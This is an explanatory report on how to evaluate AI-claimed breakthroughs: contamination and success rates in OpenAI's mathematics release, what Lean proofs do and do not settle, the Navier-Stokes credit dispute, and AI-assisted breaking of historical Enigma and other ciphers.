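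One mistake in OpenAI's release could invalidate several results, because some proofs depend on others. For example, the release answers a rational-number version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which is whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three manuscripts had an independent 95% chance of being right, the answer would have about an 86% chance (0.95³) of holding.

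### What the denominator leaves out

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing how many problems it tried. In August it had released ten results by its model Astra. A user of the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumor that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of 2%. The rumor may be wrong, but ten breakthroughs would be less impressive if the model had failed on 490 other problems.

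A success rate also depends on how hard the problems are. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's 9.3% is well below the 45% the company announced earlier. Comparing the two rates makes sense only if the problems were about equally difficult. The same applies to Aletheia, which fully solved 0.3% of the Erdős problems with new proofs. OpenAI's model was ten months newer and almost certainly much stronger, but it also worked on a different list.

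The results cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Even if OpenAI gave its model all 500, the model succeeded on 18% of them, compared with at most about 8% of all the other problems. This difference suggests that the 4,000 problems were not equally hard, or that OpenAI didn't put equal effort into them. Perhaps the ranking reflects fame rather than difficulty, or famous problems offer more openings for a partial result. Extra computing may also have helped. OpenAI acknowledges that the result on the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure.

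Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, for most of the results, that procedure was a single prompt to a single agent. This would rule out later hints from people, but the prompt itself could contain one, such as a suggestion to look for a counterexample. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten results. For the other 362, outsiders have to trust the company's claim that people supplied only the question.

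A single prompt also doesn't mean a single attempt. If the model tried each problem once, its chance of success per attempt was 9.3%. If it tried each one five times and OpenAI kept the best answer, a chance of just 1.9% per attempt would produce the same total, because

1 − (1 − 0.019)⁵ ≈ 0.09.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus raised a similar objection the day after the release, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026). He complains that OpenAI said too little about its procedure, for example whether the model wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with a proof checker. This matters, but his claim that "we know nothing about the failure rate" goes too far, since the number of attempted problems gives at least a rough idea of it.

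Failed attempts also add to the cost of each result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing time per result as about three hours on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. But the model attempted almost eleven problems for every one on which it made progress. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still cheap for something that might take a mathematician months.

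### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can't referee hundreds of manuscripts by hand, so computer checks are valuable. Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such code.

A Lean file contains a theorem's statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts the proof only if it proves exactly that statement. The kernel would reject a proof with a wrong sign like the one in the withdrawn manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. This check comes as close to certainty as mathematics allows. It isn't perfect, since Lean's developers had to fix a kernel bug in 2026, but a referee reading a 199-page proof is much more likely to miss an error.

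Someone has to compile a formal proof to check it, and this can take a powerful computer. Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines. The Xena post reports that an attempt to compile them ran out of memory, and that the job took a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Readers also have to look for gaps, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing argument and still compiles the file, with a warning. *From Solvers to Research* therefore notes that an AI system called LeanMarathon left no "sorry" in its formal proofs of seven theorems related to Erdős problems.

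Once the code compiles, the statement is proved. Whether it is the statement in the paper is another matter. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but lets a, b and c be any natural number, and in Lean these include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean statement is false.

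This slip is harmless because no one could prove the false statement, and someone would soon notice the mistake. A slip that makes the theorem easier to prove is worse. If a badly written definition restricted the exponent to 4, Lean would accept a proof that Fermat found in the 17th century, and the file would appear to contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Aletheia's 50 correct but worthless answers had the same fault, in ordinary language rather than in Lean.

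Such slips are easier for a person to detect in some subjects than in others. The Lean statement of the result on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses a definition from Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked. Leech and colleagues see little room for error in it. By contrast, the company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, but the definitions needed just to understand the statement take up around 5,600 lines. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

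The post argues that the proof is the best evidence that the definitions are correct. A classification has to include every group and no others, so a wrongly defined group would probably make it false and therefore unprovable. This reasoning doesn't work as well for a theorem about all objects of some kind, because a definition that leaves out the difficult objects makes the theorem easier to prove.

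Lean code may also cover less than the paper does. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, and the post's author has no reason to think that the remaining checks would fail. But if such cases are spread evenly, the share of papers with a machine-checked main result is closer to 39% than 45%.

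Within a single project, the formal proof can cover much less than the papers claim. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which readers have to check by hand.

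Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. Early in 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, and another AI system, Aristotle, formalized the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of them was problem 397, the question from the Chinese olympiad exam. The proof was correct, but the problem had been set 14 years earlier for teenagers to solve in an afternoon.

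People also have to settle questions of credit. All ten of OpenAI's August results had Lean certificates, but within a week mathematicians accused the company of breaking academic norms. OpenAI told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). The certificates could not resolve the dispute, because a proof compiles whether or not it acknowledges earlier work.

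A formal proof also doesn't show how much humans helped. Lee and Seo's theorem on independent sets now has a formal version in Lean, but the compiled proof doesn't show that the strategy came from Aletheia and the arguments from the two mathematicians. Tracing an idea to its source requires prompts, logs and dates. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had also passed a computer check, and mathematicians still argued about whose idea it was.

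## The Navier–Stokes dispute: did an unpublished idea reach the system?

First Proof's organisers worried that trial runs might pass their unpublished questions to AI companies. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had a similar worry about his own research, because he had been putting unpublished drafts into an OpenAI tool when the company announced a proof in the same area.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official problem statement lists four alternatives, and proving any one of them is enough. In A and B the flow always stays smooth, while in C and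 D it can break down and the solver may apply a smooth outside force to the fluid.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started work. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalizing the proof in Lean and checking it.

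### How a smooth force can lead to a blowup

With u for the fluid's velocity, p for its pressure, ν for its viscosity and f for the outside force, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f.

Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and define f as whatever force makes the two sides of the Navier–Stokes equations equal. OpenAI's proof paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, explains that the hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while f stays smooth.

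The flow in the proof is a vortex that spirals inward and gets thinner. When the time left before the blowup shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the speed in the core rises roughly a hundredfold and its volume shrinks by a factor of about a million. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core's energy falls about a hundredfold while its speed grows without bound.

At the edge of the core, this vortex would need an infinite outside force to keep it going. The proof therefore adds tiny ripples, which the vortex amplifies. They carry momentum to where the flow lacks it and cancel the infinite part of the force, so the remaining force is smooth.

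### What was published and what was not

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent years using the outside force to produce blowups. Most experts leave the force out when they write down the problem, because they assume it makes no difference, as Scientific American reports. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the strategy with an abstract equation, N(u) = f. A mathematician starts with a smooth, large-scale solution and adds a small, rapidly varying correction:

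N(u_low + u_high) = f_low + f_high.

If the correction changes the flow a lot but needs very little extra force, the mathematician can repeat the step with ever finer corrections. In the limit the flow blows up while the force stays under control.

By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but only with a rough force. The Millennium problem requires a smooth one. With a great deal of help from AI, Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic made it work with a smooth force for the Euler equations and two simpler models. They had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem, although Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of the equations.

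So the general strategy had been public for years. The secret parts were the method for making the force smooth and the news that somebody had done it.

How closely OpenAI's proof follows the same strategy is disputed. OpenAI calls the two teams' proofs significantly different. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes the methods as similar for Navier–Stokes, but reports OpenAI's claim that its agents solved the Euler problem by totally different means. The published descriptions partly support both views. In both approaches, a larger flow amplifies small ripples at finer and finer scales. But in the Madrid strategy, as Tao (2026) summarizes it, the ripples have little effect on the larger flow, whereas OpenAI's proof depends on that effect.

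Citations are weak evidence of whether the idea reached the system. The history section in the September 8 version of OpenAI's paper names neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa. Five days later, Popular AI (2026) reported in a blog post, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, that the paper does mention their research, so OpenAI may have added the mention after September 8. Either way, First Proof showed that a system can follow a published argument closely without citing it.

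### What each side says

The dates below come from OpenAI, Quanta and two accounts of the dispute: Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* and Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| August 22 | They have a version checked in Lean |
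| August 28 | OpenAI begins training its new model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears that two Millennium problems have been solved and starts its own effort |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and talks to Buckmaster |
| September 7 | Buckmaster announces the pair's results shortly before midnight |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof |
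| September 9 | OpenAI issues a stronger denial |

Buckmaster's case rests mostly on timing and on how unusual the method was. He says that news of the pair's progress had reached OpenAI, and that almost nobody else he knew of was working with smooth forces. When OpenAI told him that its proof used a smooth force, he saw "a bright red flag". He had also been putting the project's drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. He doesn't claim to know that it did. He has called for an independent investigation.

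OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted its effort. "We were curious if ours could do it too," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). But the company says it realized only later that the rumor was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, and that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research, said that OpenAI had not prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs. The company also points out that its agents solved the version of the Euler problem with no outside force, a different result from the pair's, and it recognizes their priority on the version with a force.

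The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI treated Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Live Science reports that Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory". Resolving this disagreement would reveal little about where the proof came from.

OpenAI's statements about training changed within a day. On September 8 it wrote that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next evening it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way.

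The second statement is narrower than the first, so the two don't contradict each other. It covers the breakthrough in August, but Buckmaster had taken up the method about a year earlier. It also mentions only his prompts, not Alpöge's. OpenAI may have checked its data between the two statements, or preparing users' data for training may take longer than two months. In the statement as Smithsonian magazine quotes it, OpenAI doesn't explain how it knows.

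### Training on users' prompts

An unpublished idea could enter a model if a company trains it on users' conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, but doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Even after someone opts out, rating an answer can make the whole conversation available for training. Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had.

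The first records to check are therefore both mathematicians' account types, privacy settings and feedback over the whole year. If these ruled out training on any of their sessions, and OpenAI followed its own rules, the idea could not have reached the model this way. Otherwise, an investigator would need a dated list of the training data for every version of the model, because OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version during the search.

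Searching that data for the drafts could confirm that the model had been exposed to them, since de-identification removes personal details but leaves the mathematics. Finding no match would be less conclusive, because the search could miss soft contamination and no outsider can inspect the data.

Finding a draft in the data wouldn't show that it had made a difference. OpenAI could test this by giving the problem to a saved version of a model trained before the project began. If that version proposed the same construction, the drafts weren't necessary, but if it failed, the reason might be that it was a weaker model.

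Someone at OpenAI, or an agent, could also have opened the sessions directly. OpenAI denies this, and complete access logs could settle it.

### Staff who have heard about the idea

A rumor can influence a result even if nobody shares a draft. By OpenAI's own account, a rumor influenced the decision to begin. The dispute is over whether the staff also knew which method had worked.

The public version of the rumor was mostly wrong. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a collection of posts about the affair, traces it to a prediction on X that Anthropic's Claude had solved Navier–Stokes. The post had 3.4 million views over a weekend, and its author later said he had no independent information. The rumor could still have drawn attention to the right problem. Knowing that a problem is within reach is also useful, because researchers then have reason to think that a large effort, like OpenAI's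 multimillion-dollar one, might succeed.

OpenAI's staff gave the agents all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones, and assigned separate groups to prove and to disprove smoothness. After nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. The staff later used Codex to collect the best insights from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance, which OpenAI says came from the agents' own intermediate results.

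Asking for both a proof and a disproof means staff didn't have to know the answer in advance. It also makes it less surprising that some agents tried a smooth force, since versions C and D mention one. But staff could have used outside knowledge when deciding which groups to expand. Suppose ten groups try different approaches, and someone who has heard that smooth forces work gives extra agents to the two groups using them. The rumor would then have influenced the choice of method even though no prompt contained a hint.

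An investigator would therefore need the staff's messages from late August onward, every prompt with its date, and a record of how many agents worked on each approach and why. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. The prompts could reveal an explicit hint, but not why agents were moved between approaches. If the logs showed that the agents developed the construction before any staff member had heard of the pair's method, that would largely rule out this route. A message telling colleagues to try smooth forces because Buckmaster had succeeded with them would confirm it.

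### Knowing that a published approach is promising

The agents could also have started from the same published papers as Buckmaster and Alpöge. They could read a cached copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was public. Tao calls the method in those papers one of the major promising approaches to blowups in fluids, and he thought it would probably extend to Navier–Stokes. He wrote this just before OpenAI's announcement, but Buckmaster had already explained the new results to him by phone, so his comments are weaker evidence of how promising the method looked in August.

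The disagreement depends partly on how likely a system was to choose this approach without a tip. Suppose a system with a tip would choose it 90% of the time. If a system without one would choose it 45% of the time, the choice is only twice as likely with a tip, so it is weak evidence of a leak. If the figure without a tip is 5%, the choice is 18 times as likely with one, so it is stronger evidence. Nobody has measured either number, and when many groups try different approaches at once, one of them is more likely to pick this one without a tip.

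The most useful records are the agents' searches, the pages they opened and their early plans. They might show an agent finding one of the Madrid papers and working step by step from a rough force to a smooth one. That would support the view that the idea came from public research, though training could still have made the model more likely to pursue it. The date of the cached internet also matters, because if the copy was made after the rumor spread, the agents could have read the rumor there.

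The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. At ten seconds each, one person would need 7,500 hours, or almost four working years, to read them. An auditor would therefore have to search the logs or use another AI system, and either method could miss a hint in unfamiliar wording.

### What the answer would change

The Lean check shows that the theorem is true, wherever the idea came from. But the result is much weaker evidence of unaided discovery if an unpublished idea reached the system.

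If the agents began with public papers and worked out the smooth force themselves, they completed a research program that its founders had not managed to finish. If staff steered them with private knowledge of the method, the proof is still strong evidence that the agents can carry out a difficult plan, but weaker evidence that they can find one. If Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts were in the training data, the system might not have come up with even the smooth force on its own. No leak could have supplied the whole proof, because the pair didn't have one for the full Navier–Stokes equations.

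They produced one ten weeks later, for the equations without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, announced it on November 20, together with a proof for the unforced Euler equations that the pair wrote with Matei Coiculescu. Both have Lean versions. For Navier–Stokes, the pair used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Tao describes this as one of the approaches mathematicians had expected to work.

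This proof uses a different approach, so it can't show how OpenAI's agents came to use a smooth force in September. It is also unclear whether the proof was an unaided discovery, because Tao reports heavy use of AI in both November proofs but doesn't say which ideas came from the mathematicians and which from the models.

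## An unbroken Enigma message solved from a guessed phrase

In the same month as the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved a much smaller problem, and outsiders can trace most of what it had to work with. It deciphered a German army radio message from July 1941 that people had been trying to break since 2005. Astra guessed a phrase in the original text and used it to recover the key, meaning the Enigma machine settings used to encipher the message. The value of the result as evidence therefore depends a good deal on where that guess came from.

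### The machine and its key

When an operator presses a letter on an Enigma machine, current runs through a plugboard and three wheels to a reflector, which sends it back by a different path to light up the enciphered letter. The right-hand wheel turns one step with every letter and the other two turn less often, so the same letter comes out differently from one press to the next. Anyone with a machine at the same settings can type in the enciphered text and read the original.

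To set up the machine, the operator chose three of five wheels and their order, connected ten pairs of letters on the plugboard with cables, and turned the wheels to a starting position. There are 60 wheel orders, 17,576 starting positions and about 151 trillion ways to connect ten pairs of letters, so the number of keys is about

60 × 17,576 × 1.51 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰.

A further setting, the rings, determines when each wheel moves its neighbor.

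Nobody can try that many keys one by one, so codebreakers look for a crib, a guessed piece of the original text. German operators made guessing easier by signing their messages and repeating place names. Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Messages*, a page on a website about historical ciphers, gives the ciphertext and plaintext of a message that an SS supply unit sent on August 28, 1941. The message names the town of Staraja Russa twice in a row and ends with the signature HARTJENSTEIN between two X's, which served as punctuation.

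### Which positions a crib can occupy

Because of the reflector, an Enigma machine never enciphers a letter as itself, so a codebreaker can rule out many of the places where a crib might be. Suppose you have only the ciphertext of the August message and guess that its plaintext contains XHARTJENSTEINX. You slide the crib along the ciphertext and reject every position where a letter of the crib lines up with the same letter in the ciphertext.

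| Crib starts at letter | Ciphertext at that position | Letters that coincide with the crib | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GEELOREBSXEINX | E, S, E, I, N, X | No |
| 71 | KDFXOYILZEUIMM | I | No |
| 72 | DFXOYILZEUIMML | None | Yes |
| 73 | FXOYILZEUIMMLL | None | Yes (the correct position) |

At a random position, each letter of the crib has a 1 in 26 chance of coinciding with the ciphertext. The chance that a 14-letter crib survives is therefore

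(25/26)¹⁴ ≈ 0.58, or 58%.

The August message is 86 letters long, so the crib has 73 possible positions. Applying the rule takes almost no computation, but it leaves 40 of them, more than half, to test.

### How a bombe tests a crib

A bombe is a machine that tests a crib at one position in the message against all the wheel settings. The British used electromechanical bombes in the Second World War, and today a program can do the same job. There are only about a million combinations of wheel order and starting position to test. The plugboard is the main obstacle, and the bombe deals with it by rejecting wheel settings at which the crib would imply contradictory plugboard connections.

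HARTJENSTEIN contains two T's, and in the August message both came out as the letter I. The plugboard swaps T for an unknown letter before the current reaches the wheels. Suppose that letter is K. Suppose also that, at the wheel setting under test, the wheels turn K into B at the first T and into V at the second. The plugboard would then have to connect both B and V to I, but each letter can have only one partner. So T can't be connected to K at this wheel setting. The bombe tests the other possibilities for T in the same way, and if all of them fail, it rejects the wheel setting.

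On average, the repeated pair alone rules out all but about one of the 26 possible partners for T. The bombe then traces the consequences of any that remain. T's partner determines I's, which determines M's because an I elsewhere in the crib was enciphered as M, and so on through 11 letters. Any of these pairings may contradict an earlier one. A long crib with many such links eliminates nearly all the wrong settings.

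### How GPT-6 Astra broke the message

The quartermaster's radio station of the SS-Totenkopf division received the unbroken message at 17:30 on July 10, 1941 and logged it as number 172. Codebreakers call it MVUEH, after the group of letters at its start that told the receiver which key to use. *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026) describes how it was solved. On September 15, the person who had directed Astra asked Frode Weierud, who runs the Crypto Cellar Research site, to check the result.

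That person's name is uncertain. The account on the site spells it Carter Leffer, but a later comment by Weierud spells it Leffen, as does a Russian news report, Life.ru's *ИИ за 10 часов взломал немецкий шифр «Энигмы»* (2026). Life.ru says the work took ten hours and Weierud says two days, though one figure may be the computing time and the other the whole project.

According to Weierud, Leffer asked only whether Astra could break any of the unbroken Enigma messages on the site. Astra looked through them and judged MVUEH the most promising. It soon suspected a link with the next message in the log, number 173, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017. After trying many other approaches, it settled on a crib, the repeated place name ROSENOW ROSENOW. It wrote an Enigma simulator and a bombe in Python and C++, ran the crib through them and recovered the key.

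The two messages turned out to have almost the same text. But MVUEH had a completely different key, with different wheels, so people had tried the key to number 173 without success. MVUEH was also harder to solve than most messages because whoever copied it from the original form had made several errors, and because the left-hand wheel turned at the 72nd letter. That wheel moves only once every 650 letters, so there was about a one in eight chance that it would move during an 82-letter message.

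Copying errors are a good reason to guess a short phrase even if you think you know the whole text. A bombe treats every letter as correct, so one wrong letter within the crib can make it reject the right setting. If four of the 82 letters were wrong and the errors fell at random, a given stretch of 14 letters would have no errors about 47% of the time, while a crib as long as the message would include all four. The sender of MVUEH had also left the "i" out of *Bitte* ("please"), so a crib of the full text would have been misaligned from that point on.

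### Why the rest of the message is the test

The appearance of ROSENOW ROSENOW in the deciphered text proves very little, because the bombe looks for keys that produce it. A wrong key turns the ciphertext into what are in effect random letters, and 14 random letters spell a given phrase once in 26¹⁴ tries. That is very rare, but there are even more keys than that. An 82-letter message has 69 positions for the crib, so the expected number of wrong keys that produce the phrase somewhere is

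69 × 1.6 × 10²⁰ / 26¹⁴ ≈ 170.

The other 68 letters show that Astra's key is correct, because nobody chose the key to fit them. They form a German message under this key, whereas a wrong key would have produced gibberish, and 82 letters are more than enough to rule out a second sensible reading. The misspelled *Bitte* is also a small confirmation, since a program that had forced the text of number 173 onto the message would be unlikely to drop a letter.

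This makes the result unusually easy to check. First Proof needed about 30 referees for ten problems, but anyone with an Enigma simulator can type in the key and read MVUEH. Weierud writes that it was immediately clear that the key was right. Like a Lean proof, though, this check shows only that the answer is correct, not how much of the work Astra did by itself.

### What the site gave away

Nobody had published the key or the text of MVUEH, so Astra can't have memorized the answer, but the Crypto Cellar Research site had published a lot that pointed towards it. Its *German Army Enigma Keys*, last updated in 2017, gives the full key to number 173, so anyone with a simulator can read that message. It also notes that the day's ordinary key doesn't decrypt number 172 or 173, and that both probably come from a different network. A reader who then looked for other things the two messages share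 would be close to the right idea.

Whether this counts as contamination depends on what the result is used to show. Astra had access to a nearly identical text, so its success is poor evidence that it could break an 82-letter Enigma message from the ciphertext alone. It is better evidence that Astra can find a useful lead in a public archive and use it to reach a solution. The lead had been public for nine years. People had tried the other message's key on MVUEH, but if anyone had tried that message's text as a crib, the attempt had failed. Similarly, systems solved First Proof's problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof.

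Another possible source is harder to trace. In July 2026, researchers found several collections of wartime radio messages in Germany's federal archives, the Bundesarchiv, and the site announced the find without giving file numbers. Astra nevertheless correctly named two of the files in one of its logs. Weierud, who had spent several weeks researching those files, could not tell how Astra had found them. In the same log, Astra also mentioned a private collection that he couldn't identify.

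The archive collections include messages in plain language as well as in cipher, so if Astra had read the plain text of MVUEH there, that would have been search-time contamination. This seems not to have happened. According to the log, Astra had inspected catalog entries, but the archive's viewer had not shown it the scans and it had not found the original of number 172. In a comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), Weierud doubts that the files were important to the break. Even a plain copy of MVUEH would have added little to what number 173 already revealed.

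### How far Astra worked alone

Weierud writes that Astra did the work "entirely on its own". By his account, the only human input was the choice of collection. That helped, because it led Astra to a site with transcribed messages, known keys, notes on failed attempts and articles on how to break Enigma. But Astra chose the message, the crib and the method, decisions that people made in most of the other evaluations.

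The choice of message also made success more likely. *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* (Sullivan, Ostwald and Weierud, 2026) listed 14 candidates in late July, and the site marked one as broken a few days later. Of the other 13, one has only 20 letters of ciphertext, and three may not be Enigma messages at all. Astra had to break only one, and it picked the one with a solved twin. This was good judgment, since picking a tractable problem is part of research, but it also means that the result is almost no evidence of how Astra would do on the other 12.

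The claim of autonomy rests partly on the operator's word. A week after the operator first wrote to him, Weierud said in a comment on Schneier's blog that only the operator had all the logs. In a two-day run with many failed approaches, a person has many chances to tell the model to keep going or to drop an idea. There is no sign that this happened, but ruling it out would require the complete logs. They would also show how many other cribs Astra tried before ROSENOW, and perhaps where it found the archive references.

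### Three more messages and what their solvers had

In the same comment, Weierud reports that someone broke another Enigma message with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, five days after the operator had written to him. The message, FMNGI, is dated July 31, 1941. The crib was XHARTJENSTEINX, the signature in the example above, and the site had already published a message that ended with it. If FMNGI ended the same way, the crib had only one possible position instead of dozens. But FMNGI has only 58 letters of ciphertext, which left 44 outside the crib to confirm the key.

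A better copy of the ciphertext may also have helped. The comment lists two numbers for FMNGI, one of them from the sender's log, so the July finds in the archive probably included the sender's copy. People had failed to break the August 28 message from the receiving station's copy, but they succeeded in July 2026 using the sender's much more accurate one, with no reported help from AI. The phrase "with the help of" Claude is also less specific about who did what than the description of Astra's work.

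The blog post *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) describes a German radio message of November 27, 1918, in the ADFGVX cipher. This cipher replaces each letter with two of the letters A, D, F, G, V and X, then writes the result in rows under a keyword and reads it off column by column. Astra solved the message with the keyword TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG ("troop movement"). It needed no crib because historians already knew the keyword, which was in a history book.

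According to Astra, the keyword had apparently gone untried because German operators were thought to have introduced it on December 9, twelve days after the message. Nobody knows why the dates don't match. The known keys were on a published list and only a dozen or so messages remained unsolved, so a program that ignored the dates could quickly try every known keyword on every message.

The result is convincing because all 85 letters of the text are independent of the guess. The message reports that an English cruiser had arrived in Sevastopol and that an Allied squadron would follow on the 26th. Astra compared this with the log of HMS Canterbury, which reached Sevastopol on November 24, two days before an Allied squadron. It is much less clear how much a person helped, because prinz gives neither the prompt nor a record of the run. The claim that nobody had solved the message before also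 rests only on what prinz knows.

The Napoleonic letter seems to have come with the least information. Napoleon's stepson Eugène sent it in 1809 to Marshal Marmont, who was stationed on the Adriatic coast. According to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, the engineer Carter Church gave Astra one prompt and one image, and had a solution six hours later. The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) adds that Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, and that he asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the result.

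Church told Live Science that there was "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key giving coherent and historically consistent text. That is fair for the letter as a whole but may be too strong for individual words. An Enigma key determines every character of a message, but in many ciphers of Napoleon's time some symbols stood for whole words or names. If such a symbol occurs only once, a solver can give it any meaning that fits the sentence. As Church points out, the letter had also gone unsolved largely because historians had more important things to do. Like many of the Erdős problems that Aletheia solved, it was obscure as much as difficult, whereas people had repeatedly tried to break MVUEH.

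| Message | Partial information | Reported human input |
|---|---|---|
| MVUEH, 1941 | A solved message with nearly the same text | Choice of the collection |
| FMNGI, 1941 | A common signature, and probably a second copy | Not specified |
| ADFGVX message, 1918 | The complete keyword, listed under a later date | Not specified |
| Letter to Marmont, 1809 | Not specified beyond the image | One prompt, one image and outside verification |

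### How Anthropic reported the human share in its HAWK attack

Companies describe human input in more detail when they publish a result themselves, though not always consistently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use. The one researcher involved had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK.

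The researcher's background makes it unlikely that the key idea came from a human, and the cost shows how much elicitation went into the result. But Anthropic variously says that Claude worked "mostly autonomously", that it worked "semi-autonomously" and that the researcher "worked together with Claude". It says the human input was limited to project management, such as advice on which software libraries to use for checking the mathematics. That advice is minor but technical, and a stricter evaluator would count it as assistance.

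Anthropic quotes the researcher's prompts, typing errors included, for another attack in the same post, on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES. The prompts contain no cryptographic ideas, but they show that Claude had concluded there was nothing to find, that it later wanted to switch to a different cipher, and that a person overruled it both times. A summary might have called this encouragement, but the prompts let readers see that a person decided to persist and probably made the result possible. A similar list of the operator's messages for MVUEH would settle most of the doubts about autonomy.

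### Testing how agents use partial information

Many research tasks resemble these ciphers in that someone has to guess a missing piece and then check whether everything else fits. The check can be so quick that an agent can make up for poor guesses by trying many of them. For MVUEH, about 40 positions of a 14-letter crib would survive the first test, and each requires a run through about a million wheel settings. A program that tests a million settings per second would finish in about 42 seconds. It could try a thousand cribs in 12 hours, so an agent could succeed without knowing which phrase was likely. "What AI mostly brings is persistence," Church told the news agency AFP, whose report appeared in The Straits Times.

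Historical ciphers make it hard to separate persistence from insight, because each one comes with whatever clues happen to have survived. Unsolved ones are also running out. The Straits Times reports that people using AI solved most of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list within about a month, starting in mid-September. Tomokiyo expects some of the others to remain unsolved for years because there is less related material for AI to use. This fits the Enigma cases, where a related text or a familiar signature gave solvers a starting point.

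Evaluators could make new tests of this kind with very little effort. They could write fresh messages, encipher them with random Enigma keys, and give each agent an archive of other messages to search. One group's archive would include a solved message with nearly the same text, and the other group's would not. No model could have seen the answers beforehand. The difference in success rates would show how much the agents gained from the related text. Evaluators could also vary how well that text was hidden, to measure how good the agents were at finding it.

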